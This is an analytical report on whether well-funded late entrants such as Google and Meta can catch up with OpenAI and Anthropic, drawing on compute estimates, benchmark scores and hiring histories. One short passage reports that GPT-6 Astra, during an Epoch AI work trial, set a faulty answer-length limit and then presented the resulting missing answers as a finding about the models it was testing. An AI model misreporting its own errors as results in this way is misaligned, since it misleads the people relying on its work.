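# Can well-funded late entrants catch up with specialist frontier AI labs?

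## What catching up means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then adapts it to answer questions, write software or work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI turned the technology into a mass-market product in 2022 with ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, followed with its Claude models. For most of the time from 2023 to 2026, these two companies had the most capable models on the market, while much larger and richer firms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, spent heavily to catch up.

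OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading examples of specialist frontier labs, companies whose main business is building the most capable general AI models. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date, so it moves with almost every big launch. A late entrant is a firm that starts trying to build frontier models when others already lead, or that tries again after an earlier effort failed.

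Google is only partly a late entrant. Its researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all language models use, and published it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Google also had research labs and its own AI chips long before it had a chatbot. In 2022 it had no product to compete with ChatGPT, but it has since used its research base to build a competitive series of models called Gemini. Google's progress therefore shows what a rich firm can do with expertise it already has. It is weaker evidence about a firm that starts with little besides money, which is closer to the position of xAI, the lab Elon Musk started in 2023.

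### What an entrant can buy and what it has to learn

A firm can spend money on chips, data and people. Chips supply compute, the computing power used to develop, train and run models. The firm can buy them or rent them from a cloud provider. Data includes licensed text and tasks that experts are paid to write. The most important people are those who have already trained large models elsewhere.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve those predictions. This produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a useful assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as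 fixing a program and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

A firm cannot simply buy the knowledge of how to combine all this. Labs learn through expensive experiments which mixtures of data help, how to keep a run on many thousands of chips from failing, and which promising ideas stop working when the model gets larger. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for research and experiments and only a minority for final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes the same pattern at other labs. An entrant that already knew what worked could avoid much of that expense, which makes hiring very important, along with two shortcuts. One is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The other is published research, which spreads algorithmic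 progress, the improvements in method that deliver the same capability for less compute.

### Who has the compute

Compute is the easiest of these inputs to count. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures it in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100 processor. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's latest figures cover the five American labs that it believes have the most compute.

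| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

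The last column divides each median by 16 million, the reference estimate of chips in use worldwide, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That estimate assumes a chip takes three months to get from sale to operation. If it takes six, the world total drops to about 12 million and every share rises by about a third. The ranges are wide for Google DeepMind and Meta because neither parent company discloses how much of its hardware its AI lab gets.

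OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so ownership of AI compute looks quite different from its use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that those two companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

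A lab inside a large firm, however, has to share computing power with the firm's other businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, whose outside customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, and other Google products use some of the rest. Meta's systems for choosing posts and ads run on the same kind of chips as its AI lab, and outside analysts estimated that these systems used about half of Meta's total in mid-2025. Microsoft and Amazon also have internal labs, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumably use much less compute.

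The large cloud firms also lead in capital spending. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of gross world product. The large cloud firms had been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. This spending was taking up most of their operating profits. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These figures somewhat overstate the large firms' advantage, because much of what they build is rented to other companies, including the specialist labs.

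The leaders in capability are roughly the same companies as the leaders in compute, but in a different order. One common measure of capability is the Intelligence Index, a composite test score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and then Google in seventh. Yet Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI compute than anyone else, thanks to the chips it designs itself. Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the latest count.

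Timing partly explains the ranking. Google had released nothing above its light Flash class of models for more than seven months, and by the end of October it was briefly first. The compute estimates are also nine months older than the ranking, which matters because OpenAI's capacity has been growing fourfold a year. Even so, the list does not look like a ranking by hardware, since two Chinese companies that share in a national stock of about 5% placed ahead of the world's largest owner of AI chips.

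### The gap in points and the lag in months

The capability gap is the difference in score between an entrant's best model and the leader's on the same date. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a given score and the entrant reaching it. An entrant can have a small gap and a long lag, or the reverse.

Artificial Analysis published the first results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model scores 57 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that version with 58, eight points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, the best Google model with a score on it. The next day Google took the lead by one point with its new Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported. Google took 55 days to pass Astra's score, from September 3 to October 28, and the size of the overnight change doesn't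 affect that lag.

The length of Google's lag depends on what counts as a release. On October 28, only selected users had access to Carbon. OpenAI also started with selected organizations, but it promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT customers would get the model within days. If a model counts as released only when the public can use it, Google's lag was longer than 55 days.

Epoch AI publishes a rival composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose points can be converted into months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Argon at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead at 169. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two and a half months.

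That figure is less certain than it looks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from March 2025, the 90% range on the same index runs from 142.6 to 147.3, which is wider than the gap between Argon and the leaders. New results can also change earlier models' scores, because Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by October 23 their scores were 169 and 166. Comparing Argon's October score of 166 with Astra's earlier 166 would therefore wrongly suggest that Google had caught up.

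The frontier also rises unevenly, so an entrant just below a sudden jump looks further behind in points than it is in time. On a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored 160. That falls between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April, so the lag was six to seven months. The gap to the leaders was 11 points, which would suggest a lag of more than nine months at 14 points a year. The two estimates differ because the leaders went from 157 to 165 between March and April.

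### One comparison on two versions of a test

Google appeared to have caught OpenAI on September 30, 2026, when Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed Google among the top three labs again. Four weeks later the firm replaced version 4.3 with version 5, on which the two models were no longer tied.

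| | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Gap between the leader and the best open-weight model | 3 | 12 |
| Weight of tests with private questions or answers | 45% | 60% |

Each version of the index has its own scale, so only differences between scores on the same version are meaningful. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and scored 51 on version 4.3 a few weeks later. The scores therefore don't show that Astra gained four points and Argon lost three, but that the difference between them went from zero to seven.

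The larger share of private questions is the most obvious possible explanation. When a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training text, and a lab can build practice material that closely resembles them. A high score may then reflect preparation more than ability. Developers cannot see the questions or answers in a private test set. Artificial Analysis said it doubled the private share to 40% in early September to prevent gaming, and it later raised the share to 45% and then 60%. Private sets don't stop a lab from training for a general type of task, and outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes.

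But version 5 also changed the tests and their weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis dropped three public tests that had carried a quarter of the weight. It gave 15% each to two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software projects on whether a maintainer would accept them, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks. It also revised three older tests and gave more weight to coding and science. Based on its published weights for version 4.3, FrontierCode accounts for the whole rise in the private share from 45% to 60%.

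The revised tests are harder, which by itself widens the gaps between models' scores. For its physics test, the firm took 70 research-level questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If one model solves 90 questions out of 100 and another solves 80, and both get the same 50 easy ones right, removing those 50 changes their scores to 80% and 60%. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20, although neither model has changed.

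The open-weight models' results show that private tests can explain little of the shift. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of these models on version 5, scoring 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. It fell furthest behind the leading models on Terminal-Bench-Science and on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, and Artificial Analysis's methodology lists neither as private. After weighting, the differences from Opus 5.5 on those two tests account for nearly seven of the twelve points. Private tests also appear to hurt open-weight models. None scored above 28% on the private FrontierCode, where Opus 5.5 scored 46%, though Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot had also not yet released Kimi's weights at the time. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

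There is less evidence about Argon, but it doesn't seem to do well only on questions it could have seen. It had the highest score on AutomationBench-AA, a private set of 657 office workflows, in both September and October. The safer conclusion is that Argon matched Astra on one mix of tasks and trailed it on a harder mix with more science and coding.

A model's score also depends on the setting at which the tester runs it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. This 23-point difference is about three times the gap between Google and the leader on October 27. Published rankings generally compare models at or near their most expensive settings, so they show what a lab can achieve, but the order may be quite different at the settings a customer on a budget would use.

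### Benchmarks and ordinary work

All of these tests are limited to tasks that can be graded easily and in bulk. To get round this limit, Epoch AI gave models a set of tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing a chart, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model had one attempt per task and about the same background material as a new employee would get. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%, which still meant that staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

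Benchmarks seldom catch failures like these. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models being tested.

In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the employee standard, nor did the four other models tested. The test set was as small as October's, so chance could have affected the results, and one research group's jobs don't represent the whole economy. Still, leading a broad index evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Close scores on such an index can also mislead, because models with different strengths can have similar averages. For example, Lee's breakdown shows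 that the previous Astra set a record in mathematics but scored three points below Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Testers also disagreed in November about which model was best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance, but rated it poorly at software engineering. Artificial Analysis' November standings put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Since careful testers disagree about which specialist lab leads, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of whether a late entrant has caught up, though a deficit of 26 points is much stronger evidence that it has not.

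### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings cover only models that a lab has released or let testers try, but labs finish and use models before then. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A ranking therefore shows where a lab stood some weeks or months ago. Scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 14 points a year, so a ranking misses a little more than one point of progress for each month of delay. A three-month delay would miss more than the gap between Argon and the leaders in October.

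Public rankings probably understate the leaders' position. The comparison would be fair if every lab held its models back for the same time, but leaders have more reason to wait. A leader loses few customers by waiting, and it can use the stronger model in its own research in the meantime. An entrant has to persuade customers and investors that it is back in contention, so it has a reason to publish its best model as soon as it works. Entrants do sometimes wait, as Google did when it showed Argon to partners on September 30 and released it to the public on October 13. Nobody outside the labs can measure how much the rankings understate the lead, but a lag based on release dates, such as Google's 55 days behind Astra, is more likely to be too short than too long.

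## Google from Bard to Gemini 4

On February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced a rival chatbot called Bard. It ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had demonstrated in 2021 but never released. In a promotional clip, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken years earlier with a telescope in Chile. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The public got access to Bard in March, a week after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4.

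### Two labs become one

Few late entrants start with as many resources as Google had, but Google split its researchers and chips between rival projects. Google Brain, its own research group, and DeepMind, the London lab it bought in 2014, each trained language models. In April 2023 Alphabet merged the two into Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI work, as chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, expected the merger to speed up progress significantly, according to *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*.

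The merged lab announced Gemini 1.0 on December 6, 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4. Google reported that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Ultra worked through each question 32 times, and Google usually took the most common answer, while GPT-4 answered once, after seeing five solved examples. Under GPT-4's procedure, Ultra scored lower than GPT-4, at 83.7%. Google had come roughly level with GPT-4 by February 2024, eleven months after that model's release, when it opened Ultra to paying customers and dropped the Bard name.

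### The first lead

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, debuted at the top of LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Voters reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones, so this was weak evidence that Google had the most capable model. Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, provided better evidence. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 points on the then-current version of its Intelligence Index, three more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Google led that index for the first time, 33 months after Bard.

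OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly responded by declaring an internal "code red". According to 博阳 (2026) in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis credited Gemini 3 Pro with forcing him to do it. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic soon ended Google's lead.

Google regained the lead in February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and cost less than half as much to run, according to Dias (2026) in *Nothing is on Fire at Google*. Google's decline on this index started in the spring, though later accounts tend to omit this second lead and date the decline from November.

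### The relapse of 2026

Google told its developer conference in May that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it missed that date. By mid-July the model still fell short of Google's own coding goals, according to a Bloomberg report that Dias cites, and a change in the training data had helped less than expected. Investors had hoped that 3.5 Pro would improve Google's position in coding and agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Competition was fiercest in those two areas, according to IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代* (2026).

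Google's leaders had seen the danger earlier. In April, after Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster (The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, 2026). He had also tried to motivate staff after ChatGPT appeared (Reuters, *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle*, 2026). On an earnings call in July, Pichai said Google was still at the frontier in many respects but conceded it needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, 2026). He asked investors to look ahead to Gemini 4 and promised a new model in that series nearly every month.

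On August 5 Google reorganized its AI division. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took charge and began reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day to found a startup, and three other prominent engineers and researchers went with him, including Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the two announcements were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The next day, staff learned that some teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

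Two days after the reorganization, SemiAnalysis argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, because it had lost many of its reinforcement learning researchers and allocated its compute badly. It put Google's chance of regaining the top position at essentially zero. It also inferred that the departing researchers did not believe in Gemini 4, since they would surely have stayed to see it if they had. In a July report to clients, it had predicted that Meta and SpaceXAI would both overtake Google in model quality by the end of the year.

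Test scores in late summer supported the pessimists. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had led in February, scored 30 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, 23 points behind the 53 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's smaller and newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, so the company trailed by about 12 points, which put it in seventh place on September 4.

### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, one day after Dias published his gloomy essay. The model scored 53 on the index, level with Astra, but it was seven points behind on a harder version in October. Its largest improvement was in Google's weakest area: on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Argon scored 57%, up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that test with 64%.

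Google went from seventh to first in 54 days when Gemini 4 Carbon took a one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on October 28. Carbon scored highest on four of the index's nine tests, mostly in science, reasoning and knowledge. It did not lead in coding or knowledge work, although Artificial Analysis ranked it second among coding agents, three points behind Opus 5.5.

Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon, the model that held this lead, only to selected cybersecurity specialists (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). Google's own review of the month listed Carbon among its November launches (EconoTimes, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it by November 18, so ordinary customers had Carbon for at most two and a half weeks before it dropped to third.

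That same day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scores 61, Google's best result on the index so far, and ranks third behind the same two rivals, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It has also caught up in coding, the weakness Pichai had admitted to investors four months earlier. Neon scores 59 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, against 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and costs $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 and $15.47. The newest Gemini 4 model in early December was Gemini 4 Live, built for spoken conversation, which TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) describes as responding three times as fast as its predecessor.

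In late November, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the firm had clearly been wrong to predict Gemini's demise, but its own benchmark, GDPx, still puts Google well behind. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 16.4%, while Carbon is fifth with 10.9% and Neon sixth with 10.1%. The real gap may be larger, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models lose points when their safety filters block biology and cybersecurity tasks. When SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on November 1, however, Opus 5.5 had the top score with only 12%, close to Carbon's 10.9%. Both tests therefore suggest that Google had nearly caught up with the models of October and then fell behind those of November. The forecast about Meta and SpaceXAI had not come true by mid-November on the Intelligence Index, where only OpenAI and Anthropic ranked above Google.

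### Chips, staff and data

Google could afford a failed flagship model. Alphabet took in about $120 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In July it raised its planned capital spending for the year by $15 billion, and by October the plan was as much as $205 billion, according to Fortune. A large part of this pays for data centers that serve Search and cloud customers. A better guide to the computing power Gemini's developers had is Epoch AI's estimate for the lab itself, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

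Much of that compute comes from chips that a newcomer cannot order at short notice. Google began using its own tensor processing units, or TPUs, in 2015. They do the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need, and Google designs them alongside the software and data centers that run them. A lab that buys Nvidia chips pays Nvidia's profit margin and waits for supply along with Nvidia's other customers. Google avoids most of that margin and can fit the hardware to the model. In July it was reportedly developing a chip optimized for Gemini (SiliconANGLE, *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models*, 2026).

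*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips when running a large open-weight model in SemiAnalysis's tests. The tests used short, single-turn exchanges with a finished model, so they are weaker evidence about the cost of training.

Google also sells this advantage to its rivals, now including Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud division's revenue grew 82% in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter, and customers had signed contracts for another $514 billion. DeepMind cannot use the chips that serve those contracts. SemiAnalysis claimed in August that the cloud division had won the internal competition for chips, but Pichai had told investors in July that frontier development had first claim on TPUs (Haranas, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs,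 AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*, 2026). In June, Google limited even Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded what it could supply (Constantin, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, 2026).

Google took even longer to build its research staff than its chips. Brain's researchers had worked on large neural networks since 2011, and DeepMind became known for reinforcement learning. A new firm can hire some people with this experience, but it cannot quickly assemble hundreds who already know each other's code and past failures. Google's data is also hard to copy, because the company has indexed the web for more than 25 years, owns YouTube and has scanned millions of books.

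None of these advantages explains the swings in Google's position. It had the chips, the archive and most of the staff both in February 2026, when it led, and in August, when it ranked far down the list. Its data also didn't help much with coding, where an agent has to learn from attempts at real software projects. APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) attributes Gemini 4's gains in coding to a new post-training system based on realistic engineering work, on top of the large base model. If that is right, Google's long-standing assets gave it the means to recover, but the recovery depended on fixing post-training.

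### What $2.7 billion bought

Google has also tried to buy talent. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded the startup Character.AI. In August 2024 Google brought him back, along with some of his colleagues, and licensed the startup's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini alongside Dean and Vinyals.

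He stayed about 22 months. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026 and that, in the same week, John Jumper, who led the work on the protein-structure model AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic. The deal cost more than $120 million for each month he stayed. That overstates what Google paid for him alone, because the deal also covered the license, the other staff and payments to Character.AI's investors.

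It is difficult to judge whether Google got its money's worth from rehiring Shazeer, because hundreds of people worked on each model and no outsider can separate his contribution from theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all came out while he was there, which looks like good value, but he was also there when Gemini 3.5 Pro ran into trouble. Google paid one of the highest prices ever reported for a researcher's return and kept him for less than two years, after which he took his experience to its main competitor. An entrant that hires this way should probably expect the benefit to last for a generation or two of models.

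### First place after the departures

Carbon took first place twelve weeks after Dean and Vinyals left and about four months after Shazeer did. This timing only partly supports the idea that famous researchers matter less than their pay suggests. Pichai told investors in July that Google was already training Gemini 4, so Dean and Vinyals were still at the company when the run began. Engineers settle a model's design and data mixture before such a run starts, and Shazeer may well have contributed to those choices too. People who left before Argon and Carbon appeared may therefore have contributed a good deal to them.

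Google also kept Kavukcuoglu, who mattered most to daily operations. According to Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, had been running DeepMind day to day before August. The reorganization gave him formal charge of work he already directed.

The loss of reinforcement learning researchers is a better test. Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development, so researchers who left in the spring could have contributed little to the final stages of Gemini 4. SemiAnalysis believed that most of DeepMind's best researchers in the field had left. Yet Google improved most in coding and agent tasks, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the same version of the index, four weeks later. Google has not said whether the two models share a design, so post-training may not account for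 the whole gain. Even so, the remaining researchers evidently knew enough to do reinforcement learning well. Arthur Douillard, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning for Gemini, said his team had printed out SemiAnalysis's critical article and kept it on their desks as a reminder. He also said that some of the problems it described had been real at the time.

SemiAnalysis was wrong to treat the departures as a forecast, because senior researchers can leave a healthy project when investors will fund a company of their own or a rival offers more. Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the US military use the company's technology, which is unrelated to the quality of the next model. How much the former leaders mattered will become clearer with Google's next large base model, the first it will design without them.

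### Reaching first place and keeping it

Google has led the Intelligence Index three times.

| Lead began | Model | Margin over the next-best rival | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 points | Briefly, according to Reuters |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 points | A few weeks, according to Dias |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 point | Less than three weeks |

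The first two columns support optimism about late entrants. Google started with an embarrassing chatbot, took the lead in under three years and has regained it twice. The second time was after it had cancelled or shelved a flagship model and lost most of Gemini's original leaders. This is good evidence that a rich incumbent with its own chips and researchers can catch up more than once.

The last column supports a less encouraging reading, in which leading in one generation of models gives a lab little advantage in the next. The specialists OpenAI and Anthropic also overtake each other every few months, so Google's short leads alone don't show that it is weaker.

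Google has fallen further behind between leads than the specialist labs have. In September, Claude Opus 5 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on version 4.3 of the index, while Google's best released model was 12 points behind. A specialist lab that loses first place usually has another strong model nearly ready, but Google went seven months without one in 2026. Since September, Google has followed a faster schedule, with a new Gemini 4 model every few weeks, to try to prevent another such gap. After two months, it is too soon to tell whether this will work.

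The second reading fits the evidence better, and it matters more to firms with fewer resources. Google survived losing a generation of models because revenue from Search and cloud computing funded the next one, and because it already owned the chips to train it. A startup whose flagship model was several months late would have to raise money for its next attempt while its rivals moved further ahead.

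## Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has tested more directly than any other company whether money can buy a place at the frontier. Like Google, it fell behind for a generation of models and had the revenue to pay for another. It reacted more drastically than Google, which reorganized its existing lab. Meta set up a new lab and staffed it with people from its competitors, paying some of them more than AI researchers had ever been paid.

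Meta already had experience building AI models before Llama 4. Its Llama models were open-weight, and *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) rates two versions of Llama 3 as the best open models available when Meta released them. Meta's trouble began with Llama 4.

### Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, and previewed a third, much bigger one, Behemoth. Meta said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Maverick also ranked second in LMArena's user votes.

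The model in second place was an experimental version that Meta had entered, tuned for conversation, rather than the one people could download. Most readers of the announcement missed this detail, and LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer. They then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Meta had tuned particular models for well-known benchmarks, reported those models' scores and then released different models.

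Outside testers found the released models mediocre. Meta brought out no new language model for a year, and Behemoth stayed on the shelf.

### The price of a new team

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The $14.3 billion is the best-documented figure for Meta's recruiting, but it overstates the price of hiring Wang, since Meta also got a 49% stake in Scale. Kan and colleagues add more than $1 billion for buying out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

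Meta's pay offers are harder to verify. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million, including $100 million in the first year, and that offers to engineers were in the mid-tens of millions. Some of the most widely repeated numbers came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, a rival, who said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest and that only a few people in senior roles had received such offers. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the story of his own $100 million bonus fake news.

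Kan and colleagues write that some pay packages exceeded $1 billion. The best-known example is Meta's reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, but a Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Even an accurate report of an offer doesn't show what Meta paid, because much of the pay at this level is stock that employees receive over several years.

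The offers worked, at least at first. Meta had hired at least 14 researchers from competitors by the end of June 2025, most of them from OpenAI, and more than 50 by August. In October it laid off 600 people from its older AI units.

Some recruits didn't stay long. At least three researchers quit the new lab within about two months, and two of them went back to OpenAI. Tulloch joined in October 2025 and left in September 2026, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. In April 2026 Meta hired three managers from OpenAI's computing team, one of whom quit by July. In late June it hired safety specialists from the startup Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. It dismissed the Virtue AI recruits about three months later, and a spokesman blamed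 a clash of working styles, according to 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*.

Meta was also still hiring. In August it recruited Luke Metz, who had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines earlier the same year (Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). We can't calculate a retention rate from these cases, because news outlets miss quiet departures and the known exits are therefore a minimum. Those exits are few compared with the number of people Meta hired in the first summer alone, and none so far resembles the departure of the group of leaders who left Google together in August.

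### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new team began work on a model code-named Avocado in the summer of 2025 and finished pretraining it by the end of December. Meta planned to release it in March but delayed it, reportedly because it did worse than the leading models on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta released it on April 8, 2026, as Muse Spark, which, unlike Llama, was a closed model.

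Meta's most interesting claim about Muse Spark was that its new pretraining method could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild of Meta's pretraining methods. To measure the improvement, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to the results and compared how much compute the old and new methods needed to reach the same level. Only Meta has the data behind that comparison, and Maverick was a weak model to compare against, but a large gain is plausible given what followed.

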